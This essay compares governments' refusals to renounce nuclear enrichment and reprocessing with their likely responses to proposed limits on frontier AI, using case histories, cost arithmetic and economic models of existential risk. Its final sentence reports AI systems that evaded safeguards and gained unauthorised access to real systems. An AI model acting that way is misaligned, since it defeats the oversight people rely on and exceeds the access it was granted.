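*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) takes a middle position, finding that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing but does not guarantee access to either. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years. American negotiators told other governments in the 1960s that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Several countries also proposed amendments to spell out rights to fuel technology and duties to supply fuel, but these failed.

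Goodman's reading fits the negotiating record best. Neither a country that enriches under inspection nor a supplier that refuses to sell it centrifuges breaks the treaty. Anyone who wants fewer national plants therefore has to win each government's consent or deny it the technology.

### German and Japanese worries about business

West Germany and Japan had more commercial reason than most countries to distrust the treaty, because both were building nuclear industries to compete with American and British companies. Their companies feared that IAEA inspectors would take trade secrets, while rivals in the nuclear-armed countries would face no inspections. West German politicians also worried about losing access to fuel and falling permanently behind in technology.

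President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspection, and Britain made a similar offer. The drafters also required safeguards to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties. West Germany and its neighbours kept the inspectors of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, to do much of the checking. Japan then held out for terms as good as Euratom's. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

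Some politicians in both countries also resented a permanent second-rank status, and some wanted to keep the option of a bomb. But the commercial complaints were specific enough to negotiate over, and the United States could meet them without giving up much. Neither country had to stop making fuel. That demand came after India's 1974 test showed that a civilian programme could lead to an explosion.

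### Attempts to limit national plants

| Date | Offer or demand | Objectors and their reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–77 | The United States asks West Germany not to sell Brazil fuel plants | West Germany: its contracts and exports. Brazil: secure fuel and its own technology | The sale goes ahead, but West Germany promises to export no more reprocessing plants |
| 1977 | The United States asks Japan not to open its Tokai-mura reprocessing plant as planned | Japan: dependence on imported energy, equal treatment with Europe | Limited operation, then long-term American consent |
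| 1977–80 | International study of fuel cycles that are harder to misuse | Countries with reprocessing plans: energy security | No agreed restriction |
| 2004 | President George W. Bush offers fuel to countries that renounce both technologies, and wants suppliers to refuse sales to newcomers | Developing countries and some allies: loss of rights, a permanent division | No general renunciation |
| 2005 | An IAEA expert group proposes five voluntary approaches | Owners: control of their plants. Others: fear of losing rights | Mainly fuel reserves |
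| 2010–19 | Fuel banks in Russia and Kazakhstan | Developing countries: fear of conditions on their rights | Both open without requiring renunciation |
| 2011 | Suppliers set conditions for selling either technology | Argentina and Brazil: opposition to stricter inspection | Regional inspection accepted as an alternative |

The West German sale to Brazil involved the most business of any of these disputes. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply up to eight reactors, along with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Its reactor builders could expect years of work from the orders. West German officials suspected the Americans of protecting Westinghouse, which had sold Brazil its first reactor but could not offer enrichment or reprocessing plants.

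Brazil had relied on the market for fuel, and it worried about supply because its main supplier had recently changed the terms. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had promised more enrichment than it could deliver, stopped accepting new orders and made some existing contracts conditional, including contracts for planned Brazilian reactors. But Brazil was then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under military rule, so it was also reasonable for the United States to suspect that Brazil wanted nuclear weapons.

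Most of the promised business never came. Brazil finished one of the German reactors in 2000, and a second is still incomplete. The German enrichment method used too much electricity to compete, and Brazil never built the large reprocessing plant. Brazil instead learned to enrich through a secret navy programme, which it announced in 1987, so denying it the German plants probably would not have stopped it from enriching.

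Japan had nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura when President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States in April 1977 and urged other countries to do the same. Japan's fuel came from the United States, so Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. The Japanese government replied that a country with almost no oil or gas could not throw away usable plutonium. It also objected that West Germany faced no such restriction, since American fuel went there through Euratom on easier terms. That September the two governments agreed that Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of fuel in two years. In 1988 the United States consented in advance to 30 years of reprocessing.

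Japan has gained little energy from reprocessing. It had too few reactors that could use the separated plutonium, so it held about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024, most of it in Britain and France. Its larger reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho, was due to open in 1997, but in 2024 the owner postponed it for the 27th time.

Carter's government hoped that the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which began in October 1977, would steer other countries away from plutonium. More than 60 governments took part, and those with reprocessing plans defended them. After two years the participants had found no technical change that would make the fuel cycle safe from misuse. *Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches?* (Pellaud, 2005) lists three more international efforts between 1975 and 1987, on regional fuel centres, plutonium storage and assured supply. Experts found most of the arrangements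 technically feasible, but the efforts failed, mainly because governments could not agree on what a country had to promise to take part.

### From renunciation to fuel banks

The idea returned after 2002, when inspectors began to uncover Iran's undeclared work. Glaser's *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009) attributes the new debate largely to fear that more countries would acquire the technology. In February 2004, Bush proposed that suppliers guarantee reactor fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and that they refuse to sell either technology to any country without "full-scale, functioning" plants. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes that phrase in defending the policy.

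The proposal would have allowed enrichment only in states that already had it when the proposal was made. Brazil was just starting its plant, and Canada and Australia, which sell uranium, might later have wanted to enrich it before selling it. Canada in particular resisted a permanent ban on newcomers. Goodman recalls that some countries suspected the proposal was an attempt to deprive them of their rights. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, has opposed many other proposals to tighten the treaty, according to *Nuclear Collisions*.

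Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA, appointed a group of experts in June 2004 to look for something more acceptable. Their 2005 report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640), proposed stronger commercial contracts, supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, voluntary conversion of existing plants to joint ownership, new jointly owned plants, and eventually wider regional arrangements. Pellaud, who chaired the group, defended these approaches "on both security and economic grounds" in an IAEA statement. A joint plant would be larger and cheaper to run than several national ones, and staff from different countries would watch one another.

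Countries that already had enrichment or reprocessing plants saw little reason to share them, and countries without plants did not want to give up rights that the owners would keep. Fuel supply guarantees were easier to arrange because nobody had to give up anything.

Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in 2010, enough for about two full loads of fuel for a one-gigawatt reactor. The IAEA opened its own bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and finished stocking it with about 90 tonnes in 2019. Donors gave about $150 million for the IAEA bank, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. A country keeps its right to enrich if it uses the bank. It can apply to buy uranium if its supply has been cut off for political reasons, it cannot find fuel elsewhere, and its safeguards record is in order.

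No country is publicly known to have drawn fuel from either bank. A reserve might work without being used, by discouraging suppliers from cutting anyone off. The simpler explanation is that the commercial market has rarely failed in the way the banks were meant to cover. There is no sign that the banks persuaded a country with serious enrichment plans to drop those plans. The banks cover a temporary loss of supply, and a government that fears a long dispute with the major powers may not expect them to help.

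The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, set conditions on sales instead of adopting Bush's ban. Under its 2011 guidelines, a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have full IAEA safeguards and an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and information. Argentina and Brazil had no such protocol but had a system for inspecting each other, so the group accepted regional arrangements as an alternative. The guidelines are not legally binding. They discourage sales but don't bar newcomers from buying the technology, and they don't stop a country from developing its own.

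### What a national enrichment plant costs

If commercial loss explained the refusals, enrichment should matter a good deal to the price of electricity. It doesn't. The cost for each megawatt-hour is:

enrichment cost = SWU per year × price per SWU ÷ electricity per year

A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. The price of enrichment rose from under $50 per SWU in 2018 to around $200 in 2025, so the table uses $100 and $200.

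| | At $100 per SWU | At $200 per SWU |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment for one reactor for a year | $15 million | $30 million |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $1.90 | $3.80 |
| Share of cost at a new reactor ($100 per megawatt-hour) | 2% | 4% |
| Share of cost at an old, paid-off reactor ($30 per megawatt-hour) | 6% | 13% |

A small national plant would usually cost more than buying on the market. Orano, the French fuel company, budgeted about €1.7 billion in 2023 to add 2.5 million SWU of yearly capacity at an existing site, or €680 per SWU. A country building its first plant for one reactor would lose the savings of scale and have to learn the technology. Suppose it paid $2,000 for each SWU of yearly capacity, with 10% of that due each year to repay the investment, and spent $75 per SWU on operations:

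cost per SWU = $2,000 × 10% + $75 = $275

The plant would cost about $41 million a year, while buying the same enrichment on the market would cost $15 million to $30 million. The construction cost is the weakest assumption, because small producers seldom publish reliable accounts and some can draw on military budgets.

The extra $11 million to $26 million a year could be worth paying as insurance. If the reactor stood idle for a year, replacement electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour would cost about $630 million. The plant would therefore justify its extra cost if it prevented a year-long shutdown that otherwise had a 2 to 4% chance of happening each year. But the country could instead stockpile a year's finished fuel for roughly $90 million, or about $7 million a year in interest at 8%. A stockpile is cheaper protection against a short interruption, but it runs out. A national plant also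 depends on the country being able to get uranium to supply it.

Larger programmes have a better commercial case. South Korea has about 26 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, which would need around 3.9 million SWU a year. An enrichment plant of that size might match the big producers' costs if South Korea could obtain good centrifuges. Saving $50 per SWU would be worth about $195 million a year, a substantial sum but only about $1 per megawatt-hour.

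Reprocessing is harder to justify. Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard calculated in 2003 that uranium would have to cost more than $360 a kilogram before reprocessing became cheaper than storing and burying used fuel, even assuming an optimistically low price for reprocessing. Uranium cost a small fraction of that at the time. Uranium has become much more expensive since, but so have reprocessing plants.

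These sums considerably weaken the commercial explanation. Most governments that refused to renounce enrichment stood to earn little or nothing from it. Offers of cheap fuel were a weak inducement because fuel was never a large part of the cost of nuclear power.

### The other explanations

Governments may keep the right to enrich and reprocess because a secure fuel supply can matter to them far more than the average price, as Brazil's experience in 1974 showed. A second explanation is hedging, which Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) describes as keeping an option to acquire weapons fairly quickly through one's own technical capacity. Governments may also refuse to give up the right because others kept it, or because they want to sell reactors and fuel.

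Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach's *Almost Nuclear* (2015) found that 31 countries had operated an enrichment or reprocessing facility by 2012. Ten of these built nuclear weapons. Such a facility is therefore weak evidence that a government has decided to build a bomb, though the government may still want the option to build one later. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have more reason to avoid nuclear ambitions that would frighten partners away. This helps explain why states with similar security worries can respond differently to the same offer.

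Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) finds that suppliers' strategic circumstances explain sensitive nuclear transfers better than money does. West Germany's sale to Brazil looks like an exception, since the strongest motive was German industry's desire for orders.

### The United Arab Emirates accepts

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country that gave up both enrichment and reprocessing. It had already said it would buy fuel on the international market, and its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States made that policy a legal obligation. This was the first such obligation in an American nuclear cooperation agreement, according to President Barack Obama's message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009). If the Emirates breaks the obligation, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and end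 the agreement on 90 days' notice.

In exchange, the Emirates got access to American nuclear technology for 30 years and an American promise to try to ensure a reliable fuel supply. South Korean companies built four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The Emirates had no enrichment industry to close and no plan to start one. They also had a strong interest in reassuring foreign partners while neighbouring Iran was in a dispute over enrichment, so Solingen's argument fits this case well.

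The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess, but it protected itself against unequal treatment. The United States confirmed that the terms would be "no less favorable" than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour got a better deal, the Emirates could ask to revisit its own. The agreement also left the Emirates' rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty untouched in principle, so the promise did not concede that it had no right to enrich or reprocess.

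### Brazil keeps a small plant

Brazil still enriches uranium at Resende, but the plant has little commercial value: by 2022 it could supply only about 70% of the needs of the country's smaller power reactor. Fuel security was a strong reason to enrich uranium in 1975, but it is a weaker one now because Brazil has bought enrichment abroad for decades.

Military and national ambitions explain more of Brazil's decision to keep enrichment. Its navy developed the centrifuges and wants a nuclear-powered submarine, which needs enriched fuel. Brazil also ran a secret programme with possible weapons uses until civilian leaders closed it down around 1990. It has since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspection, but in 2004 it hid parts of its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind screens, saying it had to protect its technology.

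Brazilian officials object to taking on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. As of September 2026, Brazil still had no Additional Protocol, although the Arms Control Association notes that the United States continues to encourage it to adopt one. Brazil and Argentina do accept inspections by each other, which suggests that Brazil cared about reciprocity as well as secrecy.

### South Korea asks for more freedom

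South Korea has the best energy case of the countries that want more freedom to enrich and reprocess. It buys its uranium and enrichment abroad, has a large fleet of reactors and is running short of space to store used fuel. It also exports reactors, and could sell fuel with them if it made its own.

Under its current agreement with the United States, South Korea may enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20% only if a joint high-level commission agrees. The United States opposed using this option for a long time, until November 2025. Formal talks began in June 2026. A South Korean spokesman said the enrichment and reprocessing talks were "purely for civilian and commercial purposes", according to Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines, which would need a separate agreement because they are military.

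유 (2026), in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*, reported that by July the talks were moving much more slowly than expected. In late October South Korea still needed American consent. An American official saw opportunities to cooperate on both technologies but said there were still "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

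South Korea's commercial case is unusually strong, but other motives remain. Hedging cannot be ruled out, because the country had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, and has a public that often tells pollsters it wants a bomb. The desire for equal treatment is just as visible in the debate. South Koreans have long compared their terms with Japan's, and after the Saudi agreement The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) pointed to a new inconsistency.

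### Iran refuses at a far higher price

Iran has suffered sanctions and war over an enrichment programme with almost no commercial use. It has one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies the fuel. Iran invested in a French enrichment company in the 1970s, but after the 1979 revolution it never received the fuel it expected. That failure explains some distrust of foreign promises, but supplying one reactor would not justify the losses from sanctions and war.

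Weapons hedging is a much more convincing explanation for Iran than for other states. Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors, and the IAEA later reported evidence of possible military dimensions. By early 2026 Iran had about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which power reactors like Bushehr do not need. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, gave another reason that February. He said the insistence on enrichment was "not merely technical or economic" but came from a desire for "independence and dignity", according to Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*. A minister would obviously prefer that explanation to a military one. But Iran was still demanding recognition of the right even though it said it was not enriching after the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025. Either pride or a wish to restart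 the programme later could explain this.

Iran also set a precedent for the right to enrich. Pandey (2026) argues that Iran challenged the practice of denying the technology to newcomers, and that the 2015 nuclear deal helped normalise its enrichment. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left it in 2018, which gave Iran a reason to doubt any new deal that traded lasting limits for promises a later president could withdraw.

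In the February talks, Iran was reportedly preparing to offer a pause of three to five years, followed by a regional consortium and enrichment to only 1.5%. The United States wanted three nuclear sites dismantled and a permanent end to enrichment, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iran's reported offer would have kept enrichment lawful, though with almost no commercial value. The two sides left Geneva without a deal on 26 February, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran later that month.

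The war did not settle the question. In November the secretary of Iran's national security council repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) that, according to the foreign ministry, Iran had held no nuclear talks lately and did not plan to suspend or reduce enrichment. Six days later, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described negotiations as stalled over the stockpile. The accounts agree on Iran's refusal but differ on whether the two sides were talking.

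### Saudi Arabia waits and gets better terms

Saudi Arabia had no power reactors when it refused the terms the Emirates had accepted. Negotiations with the United States lasted more than a decade, largely because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or adopt an Additional Protocol. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement without those conditions.

Before Saudi Arabia can start enriching under the agreement, the two governments must complete a two-year study of whether enrichment there makes sense, and then agree in writing. Enrichment would initially be limited to 5%, and the limit could rise to 20% after a further study. One option is a plant that Americans would build and run without giving the Saudis access to the centrifuge technology. If the study finds against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years, according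 to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

Saudi Arabia says it wants to diversify its energy supply and sell fuel abroad. Its two planned reactors would have a combined output of 2.8 gigawatts, and buying enrichment for them would cost only about $42 million to $84 million a year. A plant that also exported could be larger, but it would have to compete with experienced producers. An international survey also called some of the country's uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. The business case may improve, but it does not explain why Saudi Arabia has refused for a decade to give up the right to enrich.

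Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave a clearer military reason in 2018, saying that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, the former US official Allison Minor interprets the enrichment option as a political message to Iran about Saudi Arabia's regional ambitions. Hedging and status both fit this case better than energy security does.

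Reactor exports help explain why the United States gave way. The reactors would bring Westinghouse tens of billions of dollars in work, and Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. The Arms Control Association doubts that either country would have sold it enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of Russian fuel. American companies could also lose fuel sales if Saudi Arabia made its own fuel.

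The terms were still uncertain in late 2026. The day after the signing was announced, President Donald Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment" and that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, as Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner* reported. Neither condition is in the text his administration sent to Congress in August. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) said the agreement would probably take effect later that month, though the new Democratic majorities in Congress could make it harder to carry out.

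Other governments have already compared the terms with their own. *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East* (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026) reports that an Iranian spokesman accused the United States of "a history of discrimination". Trump has suggested a 15- to 20-year halt to enrichment in Iran, which will be harder to defend if a plant could open across the Gulf much sooner. The United Arab Emirates, the first to accept the strictest terms, could now use the clause in its agreement to ask for the option it gave up in 2009.

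## How costs enter a government's decision on AI limits

The nuclear disputes suggest what a government weighs when someone asks it to give up a technology. As a simple rule, it accepts a limit on AI if:

risk reduction it believes in + assurance that rivals are bound + benefits offered > forgone output + loss of relative position + lost option value

No ministry calculates this with real numbers, and the terms affect one another. Suppose a government thinks a universal limit would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but sees only a 50% chance that its rivals would comply. It should expect a reduction of about half a point, because a rival that kept training could cause the same catastrophe. That rival would also pull ahead, so weak assurance also worsens the loss of relative position.

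Lost economic output was the deciding factor in almost none of the nuclear cases. The Soviet Union in 1946 cared about assurance and relative position, and India in 1956 mainly wanted to keep its options open. The United Arab Emirates had no enrichment industry to lose when it agreed to forgo enrichment in 2009. Saudi Arabia held out for a decade over the right to enrich, though that right would have earned it little.

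Forgone output matters much more with AI. The largest data-centre owners alone expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and their shareholders will defend that investment. Millions of people also use AI products every day, so a limit that covered inference would take away something voters already have.

AI also changes faster than treaties do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead that could grow or vanish during a long negotiation. Finke expects governments to want a way out in case their view of the risks changes, and suggests a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so the signatories could respond before an outsider caught up. An easy exit lets governments change course,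 but it also makes each signatory less sure that the others will stay.

### What a lower risk of death is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has put a price on the risk. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety rules. From this, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what it is worth to avoid a 1% risk of death:

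1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

The arithmetic behind the $100,000 figure is right. American output per person is about $85,000 a year, so $100,000 is about 14 months of output per person. Consumption per person was $56,000 in 2023, so the same sum is about 21 months of the average American's consumption.

Nobody would have to pay this sum at once, because it reflects the value of perhaps 40 more years of life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or 6% of output per person, and over 10 years, 12%. Jones estimates 5 to 10% of income a year, counting only people alive now.

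He then allows for the chance that the money achieves little. In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Jones starts with cautious inputs. He sets the risk at 1%, the value of a life at 180 times a year's consumption, and the effectiveness of spending at 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 1.8% of GDP a year. He also ran a fuller version of the model ten million times with varied inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

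Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A limit on AI has a different cost, the output that people forgo, but his value of life still gives a break-even point:

risk reduction needed = cost per person ÷ $10 million

| Cost of the limit to the United States | Cost per person | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion of AI company value, once | $2,900 | 0.03 percentage points |
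| 1% of output a year for ten years | $8,500 | 0.09 points |
| 5% of output a year for ten years | $42,500 | 0.43 points |
| Growth of 2% a year instead of 10% for ten years | $540,000 | 5.4 points |

The table assumes 340 million Americans and does not discount later years. Its weakest input is the cost of the limit, since nobody knows how much frontier AI would add to growth. If the limit cost investors about as much as a permanent freeze would put at risk at Anthropic, a government would only need to believe that the limit reduces the risk by about one in 3,000. If AI would otherwise make the whole economy grow by 10% a year, the government would need to believe that the limit reduces the risk by about one in 19.

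The last row leaves out everything after the tenth year, which makes the cost too low. It also treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, which makes the cost too high, because people who are already rich gain less from more income. An earlier model, in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, allows for this. It recommends using advanced AI as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < extra growth per year ÷ extinction risk per year

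The left side is about 6 for an average American today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10, so society should go ahead. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5 and society should stop immediately. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", so the model illustrates how the choice depends on growth and risk without establishing which choice is right.

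How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under one standard assumption, people should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another, in which extra consumption loses its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, becoming 57% richer and accepting a 4% chance of extinction. Larger risks become acceptable if AI also helps people live longer.

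Jones points out that poorer people would take bigger gambles for higher living standards. By his formula, on the more cautious assumption, Americans would refuse to start if the yearly risk were above about 1.7%, while people who consume half as much would refuse only above 4%. A poorer country could therefore agree with the United States about the danger and still reject a limit the United States wanted.

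Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a far stricter limit. It finds that society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even if AI raised growth to 30% a year. The acceptable risk varies more than a hundredfold across these models, so a government could find a respectable one to support almost any decision.

### Why a government might pay much less

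Elected leaders may give little weight to harm that comes after they leave office. If a 1% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, only 0.2 percentage points fall within a four-year presidential term. A president who ignored the risk after that term would value the protection at $20,000 a person instead of $100,000, while most of the economic cost would come immediately.

Actual government spending also suggests a lower value of life. Gans reports in *i think we will be ok* that the economist Judy Chevalier derived a value of about $750,000 a life from spending on asteroid protection. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth only $7,500 a person. In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by the value of the lives at stake is more than 1. With his main inputs the product is 3, but with Chevalier's value it falls to about 0.2, so the best amount to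 spend is nothing. But governments may spend too little on asteroid protection, in which case her figure understates how much people value their lives.

Doubt about the risk has the same effect, because the optimal spending in Jones's model again falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. He compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Americans could already see people dying of Covid-19, whereas a government considering a limit on AI has to act on a forecast that its own advisers may dispute.

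Governments also consider how much they gain relative to their rivals, which Jones leaves out because his model has no rival countries. A limit might make Americans and Chinese safer by the same amount and still look like a loss to whichever government expected to win the race.

### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development and has given several reasons. Shortly after Amodei's essay in September 2026, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In a November post, he promised to work with states that wanted to become "RICH" from the technology (RadarOnline, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*).

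On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* adds that he did not want American innovation under foreign control. His stated reasons include doubt about the risk and concern about America's position relative to other countries, lost output and sovereignty. Wanting to protect share prices or the companies that lobby him could also explain his refusal, but this is an inference.

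The Trump administration does accept some limits. In September the leading developers signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump called morally binding. Officials met the companies again in early December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies promised to have the auditors in place by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord relies on self-regulation and doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model.

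The Chinese government has also rejected calls to slow down, although it supports international cooperation on safety, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. China's top diplomat wants to speed up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor. When he met Trump on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement does not commit China to any limit on training.

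US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in September, in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced its launch that month. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he wants a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models before release. He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

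After the November meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a licensing rule for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from remotely using American chips there. The dialogue may slowly build assurance, but the United States is still trying to widen its lead.

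### Middle powers, the European Union and Congress

On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa. They want mandatory testing before deployment and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body, which could write common rules, help governments check that others follow them, and call meetings once AI reached agreed levels of capability. The call is not binding and includes no ceiling on training.

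The European Union's AI Act regulates the largest models but puts no ceiling on training. However, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, signed the call, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts the Commission alongside 21 countries. France did not sign, so her signature doesn't commit every member state.

Mesazhi notes that Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either. Along with the United States, China and France, these countries have most of the large national AI programmes. They may have stayed out to protect them, but this is an inference and the evidence is mixed. The Emirates signed despite having a large programme, and the call would not stop any country from training a model. Japan, South Korea and Britain may instead have wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States.

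More governments may have joined since. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They say that over 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, probably the September call. They want middle powers to admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developers accept testing and independent audits, and to agree on red lines before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep some technological independence. Controlling market access would give middle powers influence over companies that want to sell in their markets, but hardly any over a model that a government trains for its own use.

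The strictest proposal in the US Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Free Beacon opinion article *The Perils of Pausing AI* describes their bill as a ban on building more AI computing capacity in the United States and on related exports. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez say they want to stop a race that could eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or produce an AI that destroys the planet.

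The bill would cost more than a training limit in one respect, because it would also stop growth in the computing that serves customers. The Free Beacon calls the approach unilateral disarmament. The export ban would slow some rivals, but China also makes its own chips and would have no obligation to stop. Under the decision rule, the bill would provide very little assurance and cause a large loss of relative position. In September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI. The Democrats' new majorities may help the bill get a hearing, but Trump could veto it.

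### Does restraint become harder with time?

A government that is unsure about the risk may prefer to wait for better evidence. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that waiting could remove the option to act, and he lists 15 ways this could happen. For example, chips could spread to places that nobody monitors, or better methods could reduce the compute needed for training so much that a compute limit no longer worked. He judges five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

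The economic part of Barnett's argument is that people will come to depend on AI, investors will commit money on the assumption that models keep improving, and richer AI companies will lobby harder. The costs of a limit would then be larger and more visible. Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible, so he does not grade these as the worst problems.

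The spending figures support him. Capital expenditure by the largest data-centre owners grows about 70% a year. If the cost of a limit grew at the same pace, it would nearly triple in two years, and a government would have to expect almost three times as much risk reduction to make the same decision. The true cost probably grows more slowly, because owners can rent their chips to other users. Daily use of AI also adds little to the cost of the kind of limit Barnett recommends, which lets people keep running existing models.

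Visible incidents may, however, make people want limits. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, traces a sequence from the attack on Hugging Face in July to an open letter by over 1,300 employees of AI companies, then to Amodei's essay and the White House accord. It also cites a September poll, without naming the pollster, in which a majority favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. The September call is better evidence because its signatories themselves cite AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Barnett accepts that job losses and misuse could reduce public support for AI.

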